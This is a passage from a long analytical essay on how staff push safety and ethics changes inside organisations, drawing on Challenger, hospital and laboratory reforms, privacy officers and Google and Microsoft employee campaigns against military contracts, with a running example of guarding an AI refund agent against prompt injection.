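The scenarios in the ACM experiment also made the choice obvious by describing the ethical problem in a paragraph and offering two possible answers. At work, the problem may be one line in a long change that an AI agent wrote. Boyd's task was closer to real work because participants had to find the problem themselves, but they didn't have to persuade anyone to fix it. Neither did the engineers in the study by Cowgill and colleagues, who controlled their own algorithms and had no product manager to overrule them. Success with a tool in an experiment is therefore weak evidence that it will work when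 the fix delays a launch.

### A field experiment on release reviews

A company with many launches could test some of this on its own release reviews by randomising changes to the review form, as many software firms already do with product changes in A/B tests.

Suppose a large software company randomly assigns half its product teams to keep the current form. The other teams get the same form with one extra question, "How could text from a stranger make this product spend money or reveal private data?", and a short account of a similar product that failed. The company should assign whole teams rather than individuals, because teammates with different forms would compare them.

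The same trial could also test how objections are framed. When reviewers find a problem, they send the team a note with the likely cost to the company. For a random half of the teams in each group, the note also says who would be harmed and which of the company's promises the launch would break. Because every note includes the cost estimate, the comparison shows what the moral argument adds to a business case. Each launch counts towards both comparisons, so the company doesn't need a second trial.

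The company would then record:

- whether the team finds a weakness that reviewers have planted in a test copy of the product, much as Boyd planted problems in the jewellery plan
- whether the team fixes serious problems before launch, as judged by someone who doesn't know which form or note it received
- days of delay and hours of engineering time
- complaints and losses in the three months after launch
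- whether teams still answer the question properly a year later

The planted weakness tests whether people get better at finding problems, since a longer form could lead them to report more problems without improving that skill. Fixes before launch measure the effect on the product, and the check after a year measures adoption.

The trial would need hundreds of launches. Suppose teams now fix a serious problem before 30% of launches, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 45%. A standard calculation gives about 325 launches. Launches by the same team tend to be similar, so each one adds less information than a launch by a new team would. If each team launches five products and the correlation between a team's launches is 0.1, the trial would need 40% more launches, or about 455 by 91 teams.

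The maker of the refund agent couldn't run this experiment alone. Detecting even a jump from 30% to 60% would take about 84 launches, before adjusting for launches being grouped by team. Several small firms could pool their results, perhaps through a supplier whose release software they all use.

The trial should not put anyone's job at risk. Reviewers should send the notes in the name of the review team, so that no engineer has to deliver an objection in randomly assigned wording. Teams in every group should immediately fix any problem that could seriously hurt someone. A company could also invite randomly chosen staff to raise concerns and compare their later performance ratings with everyone else's. That would be the most direct measure of how speaking up harms careers, but it would expose the people invited to that harm. The company should therefore protect their ratings first, but the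 ratings would then no longer show the harm.

Before the trial starts, the company should write down what result would make it keep the new form, for example a rise of ten percentage points in the share of launches with a serious problem fixed, with no more than two days of extra delay. Otherwise managers can ignore a result they don't like. A rank-and-file engineer can't order such a trial, but she can take the extra question and the calculation to whoever owns the review form. The request is fairly small, since half the teams would keep using the current form.

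## Safety, ethics, privacy and security staff in other fields

Hardly anyone has followed a safety practice inside an AI company for as long as a year. Factories, hospitals, laboratories and software firms have employed people to prevent harm for much longer, and researchers have observed some of them at work for years. Their records give a better idea of which internal efforts last, although some hazards in those fields, such as open stairwells, are much more familiar than those of a language model.

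### Safety work and the safety of work

A company can spend a lot on safety without making anyone safer. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", the activities an organisation carries out to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, and demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders. Administrative safety work involves setting and following rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace.

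Suppose a building crew works beside an open stairwell. The supervisor gives a morning talk about safety, files a form to show it took place, and updates the written procedure for working at height. Any of these might make someone more careful, but a guard rail would protect even a worker who ignored all three. The form helps least because it only records the talk.

In a 2018 paper, Rae, Provan and two colleagues called this kind of paperwork safety clutter. It builds up when two forms cover the same hazard, when managers apply a rule meant for one dangerous site to every site, or when instructions go into more detail than the job needs. It is hard to remove because few managers want to risk an accident happening soon after they cancel a safety form.

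*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social safety work, and that their organisations made it difficult for them to make physical changes. They often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. Responsible-AI staff are in a similar position, since they find it easier to measure risks than to fix them.

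Regulators can add to the problem. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session for the Australian workplace regulator Comcare, asked what evidence inspectors have that regulating management systems protects frontline workers. But some safety work that prevents no injuries is still worth doing, because a company that doesn't demonstrate its safety to outsiders may lose the contract that pays for the guard rail.

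The engineer on the refund agent can sort her requests by which bad refunds each would stop. The cap stops a fraudulent $400 refund whether or not anyone remembers the policy, while a report on prompt injection prevents bad refunds only if somebody acts on it.

### The night before the Challenger launch

Engineers can have strong evidence of a physical hazard and still lose the argument. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal. In a conference call with NASA, they recommended against any launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

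NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer. A senior executive told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch, without polling the engineers. A seal failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

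The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings, which made their evidence look weaker than it was. Some of those flights had taken place in warm weather, so temperature didn't appear to matter much. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the US president, also counted the flights without damage. O-rings were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about one in 300. An engineer who reports that 12 attacks on a model succeeded should likewise say how many failed, and under what conditions.

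A better chart might not have stopped the launch. The engineers felt they had to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior manager at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so his superior signed it.

Over several years, NASA and Thiokol repeatedly found O-ring damage, studied it and accepted it as an ordinary risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she argued that the managers had not simply broken the rules to keep to a schedule. On her account, the engineers were also arguing against their own company's earlier judgements. The refund team could drift in the same way if it launches once with three successful attacks out of 300, then with six, then with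 ten. It would do better to decide before the first exception how many successful attacks would stop a launch.

### The right to stop work

McDonald could refuse to take part, but he couldn't stop the launch. Some workplaces give staff more power. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. If they can't fix it in time, the line stops. Pulling the cord is an ordinary part of the job, and most pulls cause no stoppage, so a worker doesn't have to be certain or brave to do it.

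The law protects a much narrower right. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court heard the case of two maintenance workers who had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor. A colleague had fallen through the screen to his death less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent the men home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them in writing. The court upheld a regulation that protects employees who refuse a task if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and have no time to get an inspection.

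That regulation covers danger to the workers themselves. The engineer on the refund agent is in no danger, so her right to stop work would have to come from company policy, and it needn't be a veto over the launch. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) has two questions in its title, and the second is often more useful for software. Anyone on the team, including customer support staff, could have permission to switch the agent from paying refunds to proposing them. This would slow shops down somewhat without losing them money. Only someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch could switch payments back on, and they would have to write down why.

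A reversible pause like this, which causes little disruption, should meet less resistance than a request to delay a launch. It is also easier to abuse, for example by a support team that dislikes the agent, so the company should record who used it and what they had seen.

### How ethics officers win standing

Even a formal position doesn't guarantee that colleagues will listen. Many companies created the job of ethics and compliance officer after scandals. In *Legitimating the legitimate*, Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues (2014) found that companies had hired most of these officers to address outsiders' doubts about the company's legitimacy. The officers then faced major challenges to their own legitimacy inside the company.

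Niki den Nieuwenboer told the University of Kansas that some managers find ethical questions harder to talk about and easier to ignore. Results are also hard to show, because more calls to an ethics hotline could mean that employees have come to trust it or that misconduct has increased. An officer who promises to reduce calls could do so by making the hotline useless, without reducing misconduct.

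Officers have to earn standing through their dealings with colleagues, which puts a personal strain on them. In *Growth through ethical identity work* (2024), den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues describe officers who feel threatened as they do their jobs and torn between personal and impersonal ways of dealing with people. An officer who gets to know colleagues may hear about problems early but then have to investigate a friend, while people may stop confiding in one who keeps a distance to avoid this. The researchers also found that officers grew ethically as they worked through these tensions. Both studies rest largely on interviews with the officers, so they are better evidence about the job than about whether misconduct fell.

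A rank-and-file engineer starts with an advantage because her colleagues already respect her for building the product. She could lose that respect if she becomes the team's unofficial inspector and stops helping with anything else.

### A sticker above the sink

Laboratory staff at one American university turned a vague policy into something busy people could follow. Huising and Silbey's *Governing the gap* (2011) draws on six years of fieldwork at the university, which they call Eastern and which had more than 500 laboratories. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. All but one were minor, and the university had no history of spills or leaks. The agency mainly complained that nobody could tell who was responsible for what.

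Eastern agreed to build a safety management system and hired coordinators to make it work in each department. The university's existing safety specialists mostly ignored the coordinators, and the specialists' documents didn't help much. One included a question about whether chemicals were stored "appropriately when not in use", but didn't define "appropriately" or "not in use". The coordinators lost face whenever they couldn't answer scientists' questions.

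At a weekly meeting, the coordinators found they had all heard different advice about what could go down a laboratory drain. They asked specialists, scientists, plumbing staff and a coordinator's spouse. Some scientists believed equipment in the basement purified whatever they poured away. One old building once had such a system, and several others had tanks of limestone chips to neutralise acid, but renovations had removed or disconnected some of them. Scientists who moved to a new building had kept their old habits and taught them to younger colleagues.

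The coordinators pressed for a single rule, and a sticker went up above sinks across the university. It lists 11 categories of substance that can go down the drain, and everything else goes into bottles for a contractor to collect. The specialists objected that no single rule suited every laboratory and that this one would create unnecessary waste. They were probably right, but people could follow the sticker without calling a specialist.

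The EPA came back in the seventh year and declared the university compliant, though staff still sometimes broke some rules. That is a long time for a reform to last, but it doesn't show that the laboratories became safer, because they had no record of spills to improve on.

Huising and Silbey name three conditions that they consider necessary for this way of working:

- a credible threat of outside inspection
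- time without scheduled tasks (the coordinators' job description had only three duties with fixed timing)
- managers who didn't supervise closely

Evidence from one university can't prove that all three are necessary, but the coordinators probably couldn't have traced the plumbing without spare time. The setting was also difficult. In *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, Huising and Silbey explain that laboratories often escape rules because professors have high status and outsiders can't easily understand their work. The same is true of many AI research teams.

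The arrangement was more fragile than it looked. Administrators praised the best coordinators for their individual talent and didn't notice how much the coordinators relied on one another, so a manager looking for savings could easily have cancelled the weekly meeting.

### Two hospitals and one reform

Eastern's leaders wanted the reform, and the specialists who disliked it could do little to punish the coordinators. In *Operating Room*, Kellogg (2009) studied a reform whose opponents could damage people's careers. A new rule limited American surgical residents (doctors training in surgery) to 80 hours a week, when many had been working 100 to 120. Kellogg spent 15 months at two teaching hospitals, which she calls Advent and Bayshore, starting three months before they introduced their new schedules.

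Both hospitals added a night team. Interns, the most junior residents, were supposed to hand over unfinished routine work and leave at 7 p.m. instead of 9 p.m. They therefore had to ask more senior doctors to do work that those doctors considered beneath them. Opponents of the change gossiped about interns who tried it, and some senior surgeons spent less time teaching them. At both hospitals, the interns soon gave up.

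Supporters complained to one another over lunch, then persuaded the directors to restate the rule. When the interns tried again, night doctors who opposed the change "forgot" the tasks. The two hospitals had followed the same course up to this point.

| | Advent | Bayshore |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters among the more senior residents | 12 | 11 |
| Interns | 20 | 23 |
| Afternoon team meetings | Private room, all ranks | Shared lounge, usually two people |
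| Interns handed over routine work, before | 0% of handovers | 0% of handovers |
| Interns handed over routine work, after | 91% of handovers | 0% of handovers |

Kellogg attributes the difference to the afternoon meetings. Residents rotated between teams, so at both hospitals some teams happened to consist entirely of supporters. At Advent, such a team met in private, and the chief resident, a senior resident, the intern and usually the night doctor attended. At Bayshore, the team met in a room where other residents were using the computers, and either the chief or the senior resident usually stayed away.

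Both lunch and Advent's meetings gave interns privacy, which protected them from retaliation, but the meetings also included everyone whose work had to change. At one meeting, an intern explained that he no longer had time to write patients' notes before surgery because he had stopped arriving at 4 a.m. The night doctor offered to write them, and the chief agreed that the intern could do them later if the night had been busy. A night doctor at Bayshore made an intern the same offer, but when the doctor was too busy one night, the notes were late and the chief blamed the intern. At Advent, supporters of the change negotiated solutions together in 55% of the 31 meetings Kellogg analysed, compared with none of the 22 at Bayshore.

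Advent's supporters kept handing over work because they could rely on one another. Opponents repeatedly left it undone, which angered the senior surgeons. After ten and a half months, the surgeons accepted a proposal to replace the most resistant night doctors with an intern. Bayshore's supporters had proposed the same replacement, but they had stopped attempting handovers, so the surgeons there had no crisis to resolve.

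The comparison is unusually good for a study of two organisations. Advent assigned residents to teams at random, so the reform's supporters there didn't create these meetings. They also attempted it only on teams without opponents, which counts against the idea that Advent simply had a more open culture. But the two groups may have differed in personality or social skill, as Kellogg acknowledges. Directors backed the reform at both hospitals, so the study can't show whether such meetings work without directors' support. Nationally, only about a third of surgical programmes complied in the first year.

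Advent succeeded, but patients missed tests they needed before surgery while the two sides fought. An AI team shouldn't let failures pile up among customers to win an argument. The interns were fighting for their own free time, whereas the people an AI engineer wants to protect are mostly outside the company.

The engineer could still hold a similar meeting. A refund cap brings more complaints to customer support and changes the work of whoever runs the payment system. She could invite a sympathetic person from each, and the product manager if he is open to the idea, but leave out the launch's keenest advocate. If they agree beforehand who will handle 40 extra complaints a day, they will have less reason to blame her for them later.

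### Champions in software teams

Software companies try to create such allies deliberately. A security champion is a member of a development team who takes a special interest in security and passes questions and advice between the team and the security specialists. A champions network has one in each team and connects them so they can compare problems, much as Eastern's coordinators did.

Haney and Lutters (2018), in *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*, interviewed 28 people who promote security as a major part of their job. These advocates said they first had to earn trust. They were honest about risks without making people feel helpless, gave practical recommendations and promoted tools that were easy to use. Technical knowledge was only part of the job. According to Haney's 2019 slides on the study, half of the advocates had at least one non-technical degree, and one said advice shouldn't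 make people feel stupid. Another kept quiet about some weaknesses because "If I told everyone what I know, they'd freak out". That advocate preferred to tell a few people who could fix them.

Privacy champions have a less established role than security champions. Tahaei, Frik and Vaniea interviewed 12 people whom others had nominated as privacy champions for *Privacy Champions in Software Teams* (2021). While recruiting, they heard that it would have been easier to nominate a security champion. Several interviewees thought that security had clearer terms, measures and established practices.

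The champions found that design reviews taught developers more and affected products more than general awareness programmes or training for new staff. A review concerns a decision the developer is making that week. The champions disagreed about compulsory rules. Some thought developers would always choose the easy option unless management enforced privacy, while others had seen unexplained rules turn into box-ticking.

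Companies can protect users by reporting data only for groups, but one champion didn't know whether a group had to include three people or 100. The lack of an agreed number, a problem that should be familiar to anyone who has tested an AI system for fairness, made it hard for the champions to justify more time or money. They also depended on goodwill. One, who had left an earlier employer over a project's treatment of privacy, complained that the work wasn't part of his job and so did little for his career.

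Both studies sampled people who were already committed, and neither measured whether their colleagues' behaviour changed. They are a good guide to what champions try, but weaker evidence that networks of champions work.

### The dispute over privacy officers

Privacy officers are the senior counterparts of these champions, and researchers disagree about how much they achieve. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave a favourable account in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), based on interviews with privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field in the United States and four European countries. In the United States and Germany, these officers had real influence over strategy and placed people with privacy expertise inside business units, where product decisions happen.

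Bamberger and Mulligan gave part of the credit to broad, uncertain regulation. The US Federal Trade Commission could punish unfair or deceptive practices without a detailed list of which practices counted. Companies therefore needed someone senior to predict what regulators and the public would object to, and that person would have had less to do under precise rules.

Ari Waldman's *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), which draws on interviews with engineers, other technologists and lawyers, found by contrast that many of the people who built products thought of privacy narrowly, often as little more than keeping data secure, and that it hardly affected their designs. In later work, Waldman argued that much of the privacy profession's output had become symbolic. Companies could point to policies, assessments and training as proof that they obeyed the law, whether or not users had any more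 privacy. Uncertain law makes this decoupling easier because the company helps decide what compliance means.

Both accounts could be accurate. Bamberger and Mulligan talked to successful officers near the top of leading firms, and Waldman talked to people much closer to the code. An officer can have the chief executive's attention and a good strategy, but the strategy may never reach the engineer who decides what data an app collects. If so, the officer's rank is a poor measure of success, and a better test would be to ask recently hired engineers which design they last changed for privacy reasons.

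Later evidence from development teams fits Waldman's account better. *Evaluating Privacy Perceptions, Experience, and Behavior of Software Development Teams* (2024) surveyed 362 people in 23 countries. Teams had not adopted most recommended methods for building privacy into a design, or formal assessments of a product's effect on privacy. Most members were self-taught in privacy, and most testers relied on legal or privacy experts to protect users' data. The survey suggests that a company shouldn't expect good practice to spread down from a senior appointment, though products might still be worse without privacy officers.

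The uncertainty that gave leading officers their influence may therefore have helped other companies get by with paperwork alone. A broad legal duty probably works best when someone inside the company has the authority to interpret it and someone outside checks the product as well as the documents.

### Where AI is different

Outside pressure drove most of these reforms. Eastern's coordinators knew that the EPA would return, and the hospitals risked losing their accreditation. An ordinary software firm may have no inspector for its refund agent, but a large customer can partly fill that role. If a retail chain's contract entitles it to see attack test results every quarter, the engineer has a deadline that her product manager can't quietly drop. But customers mostly protect their own interests, so this does little for other people, such as rejected job applicants.

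People in these older fields also mostly agreed on what they were trying to prevent. Everyone at NASA wanted to avoid booster leaks, and no one at Eastern defended putting acid in the sewer. Prompt injection is similar because the harm is clear, such as a refund sent to a thief. Fairness, manipulation and emotional dependence on a chatbot are closer to privacy, where experts disagree about what the harm is and how much protection is enough. Companies are more likely to produce symbolic work on these subjects. Engineers working on them should probably accept a provisional number and debate it later, as the coordinators accepted an imperfect list.

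Speed is a more serious difficulty. Eastern's coordinators had weeks to trace one question through a building whose pipes didn't change. An AI team may have only a few days, and its model supplier can change the model's behaviour at any time. Fast-moving teams also tend to lose the unscheduled time that the coordinators relied on, so they probably have to schedule time for adding new attacks.

Frequent staff changes may be less of an obstacle to new practices than they seem. Advent's interns moved to a new team every four weeks, yet the new way of handing over work became normal there because people expected it of whoever was on the night team. An AI company that reorganises every few months could likewise attach the attack test to a role, for example by making it a duty of the on-call engineer.

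Unlike a sticker telling people not to pour acid into a sink, software can also enforce a rule. Payment code can block every refund above the cap, and a test can run automatically before each release. But if such a safeguard is wrong or out of date, it fails at once for every shop that uses the agent. The test therefore needs an owner and a date after which a pass no longer counts until someone has added new attacks.

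## Staff campaigns against military contracts, 2018 to 2026

Engineers can build safeguards such as a refund cap into payment code, but they can't use code to stop their company from selling to a customer they object to. Between 2018 and 2026, employees of Google and Microsoft repeatedly campaigned against their companies' military contracts. They used much the same tactics each time, including petitions, protests and resignations, but the results were very different.

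### What the records of staff protest leave out

Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan have worked on the Collective Action in Tech archive, a public list of petitions, strikes, protests and union drives by technology workers. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), they examined a decade of protests about AI and found that workers claim a say over it on three grounds: the company uses the system on them, they built it, or they know first-hand how it works. An engineer on a military project can usually claim to have built the system, but may know little about what the customer does with it.

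The archive can't provide a success rate because it includes only events that became public, which can make campaigns look less or more successful than they were. Suppose staff at 100 companies object to a customer. At 60 of them, staff object privately to managers, and 20 of those companies drop the customer. At the other 40, staff publish a petition, and eight companies drop the customer. The true success rate is 28%, but the public record shows eight successes in 40, or 20%. If journalists covered every successful petition but only half of the failed ones, the record would show eight in 24, or 33%.

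Dismissals and arrests also make news more often than a manager quietly deciding not to bid, so objecting probably looks riskier in the record than it is. Famous employers get more coverage too, and all five cases below come from Google and Microsoft. In two of them the company gave up some of the business that staff objected to, but it did not stop working with armed forces altogether in any of the five.

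### Project Maven, 2018

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017, used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google supplied software to pick out objects in the video. Many employees learned of the contract from colleagues or the press. About 4,000 employees, nearly 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company Alphabet, eventually signed a protest letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* quotes the letter's demands that Google cancel the project, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

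About a dozen employees resigned. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers. Google needed the feature for classified work, but managers postponed it.

In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired the following March. Days later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue, so staff got most of their first demand and part of their second.

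That autumn Google also withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some required security certifications. The engineers who refused to build the air gap may also have had some influence on the decision.

### The Project Nimbus dismissals, 2024

Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract forbids either company from shutting down its services or denying them to particular government bodies. Staff who asked Google to drop Nimbus were asking it to break a contract, whereas it could leave Maven by letting the contract expire.

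About 90 Google and 300 Amazon employees published an anonymous letter against the deal in 2021. In April 2024, protesters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all. It said each of them had taken part in disrupting work, while organisers said some were only bystanders. Pichai told staff the office was not a place to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics.

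The contract continued. In a quieter campaign, nearly 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's London-based AI laboratory, signed a letter in May 2024 asking it to end its military contracts. Time magazine reported in August that they had received no meaningful response.

Google says Nimbus isn't directed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence services. Breese notes that leaked training materials showed Google offering Israeli departments, including the Ministry of Defense, its full range of cloud AI tools, such as face detection and object tracking. Breese also cites reports that the ministry used such tools to identify and watch Palestinians. Most Google employees couldn't check either account, because cloud engineers don't normally see what customers do with the service.

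### Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. Management had written the pledge in 2018 and could withdraw it without anyone else's approval.

Employees complained on internal message boards, but Google did not restore the pledge. The more lasting reaction was a union drive. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, traces the drive to the pledge's removal. By April 2025, about 300 DeepMind employees in London had sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to the Financial Times.

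### Dismissals and a partial cut-off at Microsoft, 2025

Hossam Nasr helped start No Azure for Apartheid, a staff group that wanted Microsoft to stop supplying its Azure cloud service to the Israeli military. In October 2024 he organised a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza. *In These Times* reports that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day.

In April 2025 two employees interrupted Microsoft's fiftieth-anniversary celebrations. Microsoft fired one and made the other, who had already given notice, leave at once. In May the company said that reviews had found no evidence that Israel's military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers.

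In August the Guardian and two Israeli publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied its president's office, and the company fired four more employees. On 25 September it announced that a review had supported parts of the Guardian's report, and that it had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry continued.

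Microsoft credited the Guardian for this decision. Its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, so managers were applying an existing rule to new evidence. The protests may have made the report harder to ignore. Insiders also helped less visibly, since the journalists relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company. But the people who protested in public lost their jobs, and they got only a small part of what they wanted.

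### Google's Pentagon agreement, 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use" of its models and give up its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if the company refused. A company with that label can lose military work and customers who do such work. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon made the designation.

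Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to stop Google from accepting the same terms. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the attempt in enough detail to show where private lobbying can fail.

The campaign began in January as an effort to end Google's sales to US immigration agencies. Turner thought the company had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins, and that it wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left. A few people were much harder to replace. One was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped that Dean would threaten to leave, and took these steps to make that easier:

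- On 26 February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 people reacted with a heart, and he noted their names and contacted them privately.
- Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal.
- In March he recruited colleagues to sign a legal brief in support of Anthropic. Eight of the 18 DeepMind signatures came through him, and Dean signed as well.
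- He privately arranged for several senior employees to back Dean if Dean confronted Pichai.
- On his days off he wrote a 25-page framework for government contracts, so that Dean would have something specific to demand.

The framework prohibited autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member body would review contracts. Turner gave Google's cloud business two of the seats and limited delays to ten days so that it would accept the arrangement. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would record any such decision. He also included some provisions he expected to trade away. Experts in military and surveillance law gave him feedback, and one called the framework "actually pretty good".

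At a lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. In April Turner sent the framework to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't answer his first message. One later referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked the framework but said he wouldn't hear back for months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and again got no answer. Meanwhile, senior managers kept assuring him that Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal.

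In late April, more than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified AI work. Google signed an agreement with the military anyway. Turner reports that it says only what the military "should not" do with the AI, which isn't binding, and he considers its terms weaker than OpenAI's. He couldn't bring himself to work after that, and resigned.

Turner had followed most of the advice in the research on issue selling. He found allies, offered a concrete remedy and asked little of the people who would have to agree. But nobody with authority over the contract wanted to take responsibility for the proposal, and the policy staff could block it by doing nothing. Hassabis asked for an evaluation but set no deadline, while the Pentagon had told its AI suppliers to accept the new terms by 8 July.

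Dean left Google in August. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that he went to form a start-up with three colleagues. Turner acknowledges that nothing public connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. Turner believes Dean never threatened to resign over the deal, because a threat would have won at least one binding term. This is only an inference, and Dean may have pressed Pichai in private and lost.

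The campaign probably made some officials more hesitant to rely on Google. In March, the New York Times reported that they worried Google might sign and then back out because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the employees' signatures on the legal brief had added to their doubts. Their hesitation may have delayed the agreement, but it didn't prevent it.

Google defended the deal, saying it was supporting national security alongside other leading companies. Bot Mutiny quotes a Google spokeswoman as saying the company remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Hassabis argued that Google has to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and told staff that the company's principles hadn't changed. According to Turner, Google now asks whether a project's benefits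 substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that Google can't weigh the harms of uses it can't see on a classified network.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that on 1 May the US Department of War named eight companies, including Google, with agreements for AI on classified networks. If Google had refused, the military would have had other suppliers. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework too, but thinks Google could then have turned down the deal and made it easier for others to do the same.

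### A resignation and a gag clause

Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, worked on making power grids more efficient. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she first wrote to her team, which looked for beneficial uses of AI, and asked how it could do that work without mentioning Nimbus. A senior manager refused to let her raise the subject in a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted the ones containing the word "genocide", citing a ban on aggressive language.

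Liguori also signed the letter to Pichai. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the deal and used sick leave and holiday before formally resigning in October.

She risked a lawsuit by speaking publicly, because her contract banned criticism of the company for life. Colleagues in Britain began to check their own contracts. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 5 November 2026) says that Google dropped the restriction for new employees but left existing contracts unchanged. A day later, Breese reported that an executive had told UK staff the company wouldn't enforce the clause against former employees who criticise it. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) says that by December Google was considering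 amending the old contracts.

Liguori had not changed either military contract, but within about two weeks of resigning she had helped win other employees more freedom to speak. This was much easier for Google to concede than a change to the contracts, because it would not disappoint a customer, and suing a former employee for talking about military AI would have drawn more attention to what she said.

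### The DeepMind union

A chief executive can end a petition by ignoring it, whereas a recognised union has a legal right to negotiate. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the DeepMind campaign as an attempt to form the first union at a frontier AI lab.

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) technology branch who worked at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek union recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The figure covers only union members who voted, so it doesn't show what the rest of the staff thought. Computer Weekly reported that the union, acting on behalf of at least 1,000 employees, gave management ten working days to respond. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that Google declined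 to recognise the CWU and its partner, Unite, voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body.

The talks failed, and on 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union. A CWU official complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff and that those staff had treated them as a formality. Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

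New rules had come into force two weeks earlier. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition* explains that a union now wins a ballot if it gets a majority of the votes cast. Previously, its supporters also had to make up at least 40% of the workers it would represent. If 300 people in a group of 1,000 vote, the unions now need 151 votes, when they would once have needed 400. But once the committee accepts an application, the same union can't apply again for the same group for three years, so if the unions lost, they would have to wait to try again.

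Staff expect a ballot in the coming months. Steinhorn reports that the organisers hope for a turnout above 50% and want a right to refuse, on ethical grounds, projects such as technology that lets armed forces automate killing. Management holds that the union could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts.

Management seems to be right on the narrow legal point. Under the committee's guidance, the statutory right to bargain covers only pay, hours and holidays. An employer can agree to discuss more, but the law doesn't force it to. Winning the ballot would therefore oblige management to deal with the staff's organisation, but it wouldn't give staff a say over military work. They would have to bargain for that, and a threat to strike might give them some leverage, since Gemini needs constant maintenance. Liguori told Steinhorn that a strike wasn't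 close.

### Why 2018 was different

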